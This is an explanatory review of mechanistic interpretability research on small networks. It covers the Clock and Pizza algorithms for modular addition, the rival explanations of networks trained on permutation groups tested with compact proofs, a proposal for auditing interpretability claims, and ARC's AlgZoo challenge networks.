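Modular multiplication shows what can happen when analysts use a basis that suits a different task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers used the ordinary Fourier basis to analyze transformers trained on this task, and reported that the networks used "all frequencies", with no clear sparse structure. But multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition of exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 raised to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3. *The Discrete-Log Clock* therefore uses waves that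 run over the exponents instead of the numbers. Someone who didn't know this algebra would have little reason to put the numbers in that order.

### How well the tests support the explanation

Nanda and colleagues checked their account mainly by removing parts of the computation in the Fourier basis and measuring the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
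| Replace the scores with a sum of five cosines, cos(w(a + b − c)) | 0.000000047 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The other changes improved the network. This is impressive evidence for the explanation, because deleting most of a network's signal would normally do damage if the explanation had left out anything important. Nanda later wrote in a review of the project that he had "semi-accidentally" chosen a problem on which this kind of work was unusually easy.

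The tests are stronger on which frequencies the network uses than on how it carries out the multiplication in step 2. Nanda and Lieberum describe the details as "highly convoluted". Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. To their surprise, some also happens in the MLP's ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

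Only a sum goes in, but a product comes out. The later disagreement about these networks is mostly about this step.

Knowing the final mechanism also let the team re-examine the training run. At each point, they measured how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and how badly it would do on the training questions without them. The general method began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on new questions was still poor. That accuracy improved suddenly after 9,400 passes, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method.

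Nanda and colleagues could take these measurements only in hindsight, because they needed to know which frequencies the network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of such measures, and Nanda and colleagues concede that theirs can't predict when grokking will happen. Varma and colleagues (2023) later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. Their theory passed a harder test, because they used it to predict two new effects and then confirmed them. In "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised loses the ability after further training on too little data, and in "semi-grokking" the delayed improvement is only partial.

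### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight the tokens equally. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and took attention to be the part that multiplies. The network with fixed attention still learned the task, although it can't multiply in this way because its attention layer only adds the two embeddings.

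To see how, consider the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this point depends on the sum a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. The network now has to find the line, which means doubling the angle and ignoring which side of the centre the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is

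Pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor. Modulo 5 with k = 1, the sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both have the answer 2, but the Pizza gives them scores of different sizes:

| | Clock, both sums | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| c = 1 or 3 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| c = 0 or 4 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |

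The order of the answers is the same in every column, so accuracy can't distinguish the two algorithms. But the Pizza's scores become very small when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, and small errors can then change the answer. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one frequency's circle are usually not opposite on another's. The fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only its strongest circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

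"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the algorithms apart, one of which is gradient symmetry. It compares how a score responds to a small change in a's embedding and to the same change in b's. In a Pizza the two responses are identical, because the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. In a Clock they usually differ, because the response to a change in a depends on b, and vice versa. The network with fixed attention had a symmetry of 99%, and the ordinary network had 33%.

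The second measurement, distance irrelevance, compares how much the scores of correct answers vary among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the difference explains almost all the variation, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

An analyst who expected a Clock could easily have overlooked the Pizza. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, use a few frequencies and give the right answers, and deleting those frequencies would ruin either one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Clock formula, though wrong, still explained about 75% of the variance in the scores, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fits this well because the extra factor in the Pizza formula is never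 negative. Over all inputs, the two formulas have a correlation of about 0.90.

An analyst would find the mistake only by sorting the correct answers' scores by a − b, and the Clock account gives no reason to do that. Without that check, the analyst could easily take 75% as rough confirmation and attribute the rest to noise.

Even these two algorithms don't cover most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future work.

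### One strategy for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same strategy. They compare this strategy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 = 7 × 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both.

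The theorem can't split up a prime such as 113. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron treats almost alike. At frequency 14, adding 8 moves the wave through almost exactly one full cycle, since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113. A neuron at this frequency that responds strongly to 0 therefore also responds strongly to 8, 16, 97 and 105. Neurons at another frequency group the numbers differently, and only the correct answer is near the middle of its group at every frequency. This is another way to describe the wave cancellation that makes several frequencies better than one.

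They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network adds m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.4, while a single frequency gives a lead of less than 0.002. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, so a modulus a thousand times larger needs ten frequencies instead of four.

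The team tested this more widely than earlier researchers had. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, on prime and composite moduli. In every design, the input to a typical first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. They could replace neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy under a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

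The one exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The researchers say they first expected networks to use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem whenever the modulus had factors. Early results supported this, since networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks had only one such frequency alongside others that didn't divide it, and the neurons behaved alike in both cases. The researchers then widened the theory to cover all of them. That was a reasonable response to the evidence, but a wider theory is also harder to refute. For a prime modulus, calling the method an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem adds little to the Fourier account, which already implied that each frequency rules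 out some wrong answers. The theory mainly adds the prediction about the number of frequencies and the evidence that it holds for so many network designs.

### Whether the disagreement is settled

McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points that programmers can implement in different ways. On this view, a Clock and a Pizza can both exist as implementations of one plan. The networks have that plan in common, but it doesn't specify how any one of them computes its scores. For instance, we can use the Pizza formula, but not the shared plan, to predict that a particular network will give 0 + 2 a weaker score than 3 + 4.

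A second paper from much of the same team addresses the disagreement more directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, write the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves and vary from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes 2cos(w(a − b)/2)cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), which already contains the Pizza's extra factor. If they are independent, the factor averages out over many neurons, and the scores take the Clock's form, cos(w(a + b − c)). Attention doesn't have to multiply anything for this to happen. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that a ReLU network with independent random shifts and no attention gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. An analyst therefore can't infer the Clock's mechanism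 from Clock-shaped scores.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the shifts in hundreds of trained networks and found them nearly equal with either kind of attention, which suggests that the networks use the Pizza. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

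This is a serious challenge, particularly because it uses one of the original networks. But it concerns the inputs to the first layer of neurons, and two networks can match there and still differ elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues' two networks did differ, with distance irrelevance of 0.85 and 0.17. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant difference between the shifts under the two kinds of attention. The remaining dispute is therefore partly about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm.

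By 2026, researchers had not agreed on which algorithm trained networks use for modular addition. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists adding angles, the Pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as separate algorithms. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) models trained MLPs with square waves, which jump between two values, as well as with cosines. It proves that three constructions almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the network becomes wider: cosines throughout, square waves throughout, and square waves for the inputs with cosines for the outputs. An analyst who correctly expects waves therefore still has to check whether they are cosines or square waves.

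## Group multiplication: three explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks that mathematicians call group multiplication. Another is finding the combined effect of two shuffles of five objects. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied small networks trained on the shuffling task, and each published a different explanation. All three teams knew the mathematics of the task well, and there was more than one way to use it to describe what they saw in the weights.

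### Permutations, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rule must be associative, so that (xy)z equals x(yz). The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations of five objects form another, called S5, in which multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other.

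The order matters, even with three objects. Suppose A swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and B swaps the objects in places 2 and 3. If the row starts as red, green, blue, then A followed by B gives green, blue, red, while B followed by A gives blue, red, green. From here on, BA means A first and then B.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S5, 24 permutations leave the object in place 1 where it is. They form a subgroup, since applying any two of them in succession also leaves it there. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The 24 permutations that move the object from place 1 to place 3 form a coset. The object has five possible destinations, so five cosets cover all 120 permutations without overlapping.

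A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the members. For example, if three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix. For four objects, the shape is a tetrahedron and the matrices are 3 × 3. For five, it is a similar shape in four dimensions, and the matrices are 4 × 4. These matrices form the standard representation. The simpler sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both representations are irreducible, meaning that no change of basis splits them into smaller ones. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, has seven irreducible representations.

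The character of a permutation is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix, and it is largest for the identity. In the standard representation, the character equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one layer of neurons on S5. For each pair of permutations A and B, such a network gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers C. The algorithm they proposed has three steps, where ρ stands for an irreducible representation:

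1. The embeddings turn A and B into the matrices ρ(A) and ρ(B).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the matrices: ρ(B)ρ(A) = ρ(BA).
3. The output weights compute a character: score(C) = trace of ρ(BA)ρ(C⁻¹).

If C is the right answer, C⁻¹ cancels BA and leaves the identity, whose character is the largest possible. For addition modulo 113, the representations are rotations at different frequencies, and the three steps become the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

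The idea seems to have come as much from the mathematics as from the weights. According to the acknowledgements, a conversation at a party sparked the project, and Sam Marks, who was part of that conversation, came up with the core of the algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues had extensive evidence. In the main network, 119 of the 128 neurons used the standard representation, seven used the sign representation and two never fired. The embeddings could have filled 120 dimensions but filled only 17, which is the number of entries in the two representations' matrices (16 + 1). The two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the real scores with this approximation improved the network's performance on unseen questions. When they removed the directions in the neurons' activations that encode ρ(BA) in the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55.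 Removing the directions for ρ(A) and ρ(B) changed nothing. They found similar patterns in seven groups, with transformers as well as simpler networks.

The weak point is step 2, the multiplication. The product ρ(BA) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation. ρ(A) and ρ(B) accounted for more than three quarters, and 12.1% remained unexplained. The researchers wrote out how ReLUs can do the multiplication for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. For the standard representation, they showed that the product was present and that the network needed it, but they didn't trace how the neurons computed it. The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza was also about the multiplication.

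### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They report that they "quickly noticed" that parts of their networks concentrated on particular irreducible representations, the same pattern that had suggested matrix multiplication to Chughtai and colleagues. They also relied on a version of the Fourier transform for groups during the first half of the project. But apart from the sign representation, they could find neither the matrices in the embeddings nor evidence that the neurons multiplied them.

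They then noticed that many neurons took only a few distinct values. A neuron's input could vary widely over the 120 permutations but stay almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S5, or all 1,455 subgroups of S6 (the permutations of six objects), for the one with the least variation within its cosets. Over 99.2% of the neurons in 228 networks had a subgroup that reduced the variation. Searching so many subgroups could turn up a small reduction by chance, but most of these neurons scored below one in a million on the researchers' measure.

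On this account, each neuron tests for one coset, such as the permutations that move the object in place 2 to place 4. A moves that object to some middle place, and B moves the object in exactly one middle place to place 4. BA is in the coset only if these two middle places are the same. The neuron has a number for each middle place and takes the difference between the two that apply. If the places match, the difference is zero and the neuron doesn't fire. If it does fire, BA can't be in the coset, and the output weights lower the scores of all 24 permutations in it. There are 25 possible moves from one place to another, and knowing which of them BA makes is enough to identify BA. When a neuron doesn't fire, BA may still be outside the coset, because ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, so the network needs several neurons for each coset.

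The coset account also explains why the evidence that the networks multiply matrices looked strong. In the standard representation, the character in step 3 equals the number of objects that BA and C move to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that correlate with characters, even if it never multiplies matrices.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by removing neurons that weren't concentrated on cosets, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 S5 networks. They also made several changes whose effects they had predicted. For example, reversing the sign of one input's embeddings should ruin the cancellation, while reversing the signs of both inputs' embeddings should preserve it.

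All the predictions came true, but a third team showed that this meant less than it seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity alone, so it has no useful cosets. (The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe for prime moduli are a looser idea.)

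| Change to the network | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises activations on average | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that lowers activations on average | 98% | 83.17% |

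Every change had the same kind of effect in both columns. An analyst who relied on these tests would have accepted the coset explanation for networks in which it can't be true. Stander and colleagues had put particular weight on the test that replaced ReLU with the absolute value, because it lowered the loss and the matrix account didn't predict that. Wu and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the lower loss. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the halves of x cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so using |x| alone just doubles the signal.

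### Vectors that a representation permutes

The account in which the networks multiply matrices doesn't explain why their neurons are constant on cosets, and the account in which they sort permutations into cosets doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets can mix several. Stander and colleagues said they had no explanation for the single representation and doubted that it had anything to do with what the circuit was doing.

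Wu and colleagues looked for a structure that would produce both patterns. They worked out the exact combination of matrix entries each neuron used and found that, for each input, two vectors were enough to describe it. One vector was the same for all neurons with the same representation. The others fell into a few tight clusters, and the representation's matrices permuted the cluster centres, just as the rotations and reflections of a triangle permute its corners. In a network trained on four objects, the centres formed a tetrahedron.

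These researchers also used what they already knew, guessing one of the relations between the weights by analogy with an earlier analysis of modular addition and then checking that it held.

If a is the shared vector, and b and b′ each run over the set of permuted vectors, the circuit is

score(C) = −Σ (b · ρ(C)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(B)a − a · ρ(A)b′)

For the standard representation, this amounts to the coset neurons described above, plus details that Stander and colleagues had left open. Each of the 25 moves has a neuron (or a few that together act as one), and all 25 use the same five numbers for the middle places. When a neuron fires, it subtracts 4/5 of its activation from the score of every answer that makes its move and adds 1/5 of its activation to the score of every other answer.

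We can follow the whole calculation with three objects, nine neurons, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Let A swap places 1 and 2, let B swap places 2 and 3, and give the middle places the numbers 0, 1 and 3. To test the move from place 1 to place 2, the neuron notes that A takes the object from place 1 to middle place 2, which has the number 1. B fills place 2 from middle place 3, which has the number 3. The activation is 3 − 1 = 2. All nine activations are:

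| | To place 1 | To place 2 | To place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From place 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| From place 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| From place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations add up to 6, so each answer gets 6/3 = 2 points, minus the activations for the three moves it makes. The last column shows the score that the matrix account predicts.

| Where the objects from places 1, 2 and 3 end up | Score | Character |
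|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −1 | −1 |

The correct answer gets the highest score because none of the neurons for its three moves fire. Some neurons for wrong moves don't fire either, but every wrong answer includes at least one move whose neuron does. The character explains 75% of the variance in these scores. It doesn't explain the rest because it depends only on how many objects an answer misplaces, while the circuit's score also depends on which ones. This may be part of why characters explained 84.8% of the variance in Chughtai and colleagues' network rather than all of it.

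The new account also explains a result that Chughtai and colleagues did not expect. They had expected networks to choose representations by the size of their matrices, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than the one that combines it with the sign, even though both have matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, while the other representation needs ten. A full circuit has a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. This is good evidence for the account because the data came from another team's networks. Neuron counts match the results less closely for the remaining representations, several of which Chughtai and colleagues had found about equally often.

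### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a compact proof, a method Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input, which for S5 means running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a percentage that the true accuracy can't fall below. It works in four steps:

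1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the ideal network's margin, which is the gap between its score for the correct answer and its best score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores could stray from the ideal ones.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than this possible error. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

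An explanation saves work if it reveals a shortcut. In the example with three objects, the activations add up to 6 for every choice of A and B, and the correct answer always leads by 1. S5 has the same kind of symmetry, so the verifier can run the ideal network on one question to find its margin for all 14,400. With n permutations and m neurons, trying every input takes time proportional to mn³, while the verifier's time is proportional to mn².

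The guarantee has to hold whatever explanation the verifier receives, so a wrong explanation can lead to a low guarantee but never to one that is too high. This protects the method unusually well against wishful thinking. For example, the procedure Wu and colleagues used to find the clusters of vectors was fragile, so they ran it several times on each network and kept the version with the highest guarantee. Choosing the best of several attempts would inflate the result in most experiments, but it can't here because each guarantee is valid by itself.

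They trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the guarantees.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Permuted vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Permuted vectors, the 55 networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% | not given separately |

Although the average was 50.4%, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. It ran about three times faster than trying every input, not counting the time needed to find the explanation.

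Wu and colleagues report that they could get no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone, but they describe a verifier only for the coset explanation. The matrix explanation does not specify the ReLU step, so it is hard to see what a verifier for it would calculate. The coset explanation has a similar gap, since many choices of numbers for the middle places would fit it, and the verifier had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation left open. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. They consider a high guarantee strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero only weak evidence against one.

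### The networks that failed

The networks without a useful guarantee still answered almost every question correctly. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all neurons varied between them. The correct answer's lead may then differ from question to question, so the verifier can't cover them all with one run. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum but haven't shown how.

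Departures were about as common in networks trained on permutations of four objects (48%) and much more common in networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects (78%).

All the S5 networks, including those whose accuracy Wu and colleagues tried and failed to guarantee, had neurons that used a single representation and were constant on cosets. The observations behind both earlier explanations were therefore true even of networks that nobody fully understands. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding through these failed attempts. Without attempting a proof, they might have overlooked those gaps.

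### Why several explanations fitted

Mathematicians have proved theorems that connect cosets with representations. One implies that a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations. A network that used cosets would therefore show traces of representations, and an analyst who knew only about cosets or only about representations would find plenty of evidence for that explanation. The Fourier transform's success on modular addition had encouraged researchers to start with representations.

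Ablation couldn't settle which explanation was right, because the teams largely agreed about which parts of the network mattered and disagreed about what those parts computed. Each team removed the parts it considered important, saw the network fail, and took this as support for its explanation. Stander and colleagues recognised the general problem, writing that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data", but they thought their interventions had solved it.

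Two other tests were more useful. One repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation had to be false. The other required an explanation precise enough to calculate with, which exposed the steps that the earlier accounts had left vague. Both tests depended on the mathematics of the task. Wu and colleagues needed group theory to know that addition modulo 53 has no useful cosets, and the symmetry of the circuit to make their proof short.

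### A proposal for public audits

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues used this dispute to argue that the field needs a public system for checking its claims. They point out that two peer-reviewed papers had reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and that a third was needed to show that both were partly right. Someone deciding whether to rely on an interpretability result in medicine, for instance, would have had no good way to choose between the first two.

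They propose a website where researchers can review published work at any time and post replications, failed experiments and partial results that would not fill a paper. Users would debate guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Software would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn anyone following the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

The paper illustrates an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study concludes that certain components are responsible because patching them raises the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components no longer matter. They reject the central claim, although the rest of the study was sound.

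Lan and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. One is that standards are unnecessary if a method works in practice. They reply that someone still has to define "works" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Others are that rules could discourage unusual research, or that the field is too young and changes too fast for them. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. They don't claim to know how regulators would enforce the guidelines or how anyone could afford thorough checks of the largest models. The website would also need many active users, and it has none so far.

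The dispute about S5 supports their case less clearly than they suggest. They blame "methodological inconsistencies" for making the two earlier papers hard to compare, but Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied Chughtai and colleagues' set-up. Both teams had also run ablations, so both would have satisfied the proposed guideline to run causal tests. The guideline to test methods on baselines where the effect should be absent, much as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53, would have helped more. The paper's warning against favouring elegant algorithms when forming hypotheses would also have been useful to anyone who approached these networks already knowing group theory.

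## Tiny networks with a known task and an unknown algorithm

Group theory gave the analysts of the S5 networks several algorithms to look for. Most tasks have no such theory, so an analyst may know exactly what a network should output but have little idea how the network computes it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained them on four kinds of simple task. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed.

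### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of its accuracy deduced from the weights rather than measured on examples. ARC illustrates the difference in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Anyone estimating by sampling would conclude that it almost always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs, and must keep its estimate of 0 for the rest until someone finds a reason in the weights to change it.

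ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare to turn up in a sample. For example, a network might do something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

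ARC judges a mechanistic estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. The first version of this conjecture was trivial because the advice could contain the accuracy, so ARC now requires the same advice to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. An estimate for a single network could also be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over many copies of the network, each with different noise added to its weights.

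The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. ARC introduced it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all land heads, which amounts to 256 bits. An explanation can lower the figure, but every yes-or-no fact it relies on costs a bit:

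total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

| What the analyst has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

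With the last observation, the analyst can see that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. The final OR gate joins them, so the output is always "true". The third row hardly improves on the second, although the analyst needs it to reach the fourth. A partial explanation can therefore earn almost no credit for real progress.

ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly how much luck it would have taken to find the network without training. Neither quantity is exact. The OR gate adds one bit of surprise only if AND was the only alternative, and nobody can tell from a trained network's weights how much optimisation went into it.

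### Ten parameters

The three networks that ARC describes in detail all find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each:

new hidden state = ReLU(W_hh × old hidden state + W_hi × latest number)

After the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns the hidden state into a score for each position. The smallest network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one. It makes about one mistake in 13,000 when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

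To explain why, ARC first rescales the neurons so that their input weights become +1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Call the two numbers x and y, and suppose that x is positive. After the network has read both, the neurons contain

neuron 1 = ReLU(y − ax)

neuron 2 = ReLU(cx − y)

where a and c are weights in W_hh. In the trained network, a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. Let D be the score for "y is smaller" minus the score for "x is smaller". The signs of the output weights imply that D = q × neuron 2 − p × neuron 1, with p and q both positive. There are three cases:

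| Case | Active neurons | D | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is above cx | Only neuron 1 | −p(y − ax) | Yes: D is negative, and x is smaller |
| y is below ax | Only neuron 2 | q(cx − y) | Yes: D is positive, and y is smaller |
| y is between ax and cx | Both | (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y | Always, if pa + qc equals p + q |

A negative x gives three similar cases with the other two weights in W_hh. The network can therefore go wrong only in the two middle regions, where training had to make two coefficients equal. These agree to about one part in 2,048, so the line at which the network changes its answer is rotated about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct line, x = y. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the two thin wedges between the lines contain a fraction (2 × 1/4,096)/2π of them, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate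 ARC measured.

By the first standard this is an easy win, because the calculation takes a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. For the second, ARC counts the checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
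| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048 in both middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to balance the coefficients. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The count could be reduced to 36 bits, because the coefficients in the outer regions are the weights from W_hh multiplied by p or q, so the third check follows from the second. The explanation also suggests a way to improve the network, since the middle regions disappear if all four weights in W_hh have size 1. ARC used this to build a version by hand that is always right.

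### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. Checking each region separately would already take too many steps to be an adequate explanation, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand the network by the standard of surprise accounting, but they learned enough to hand-build a network that is 99.99% accurate.

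The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC's researchers looked instead for neurons with a simple meaning. They found five. Neurons 2 and 4, for instance, have almost no incoming connections from the rest of the network, and their weights are close to

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

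new neuron 4 = ReLU(latest number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

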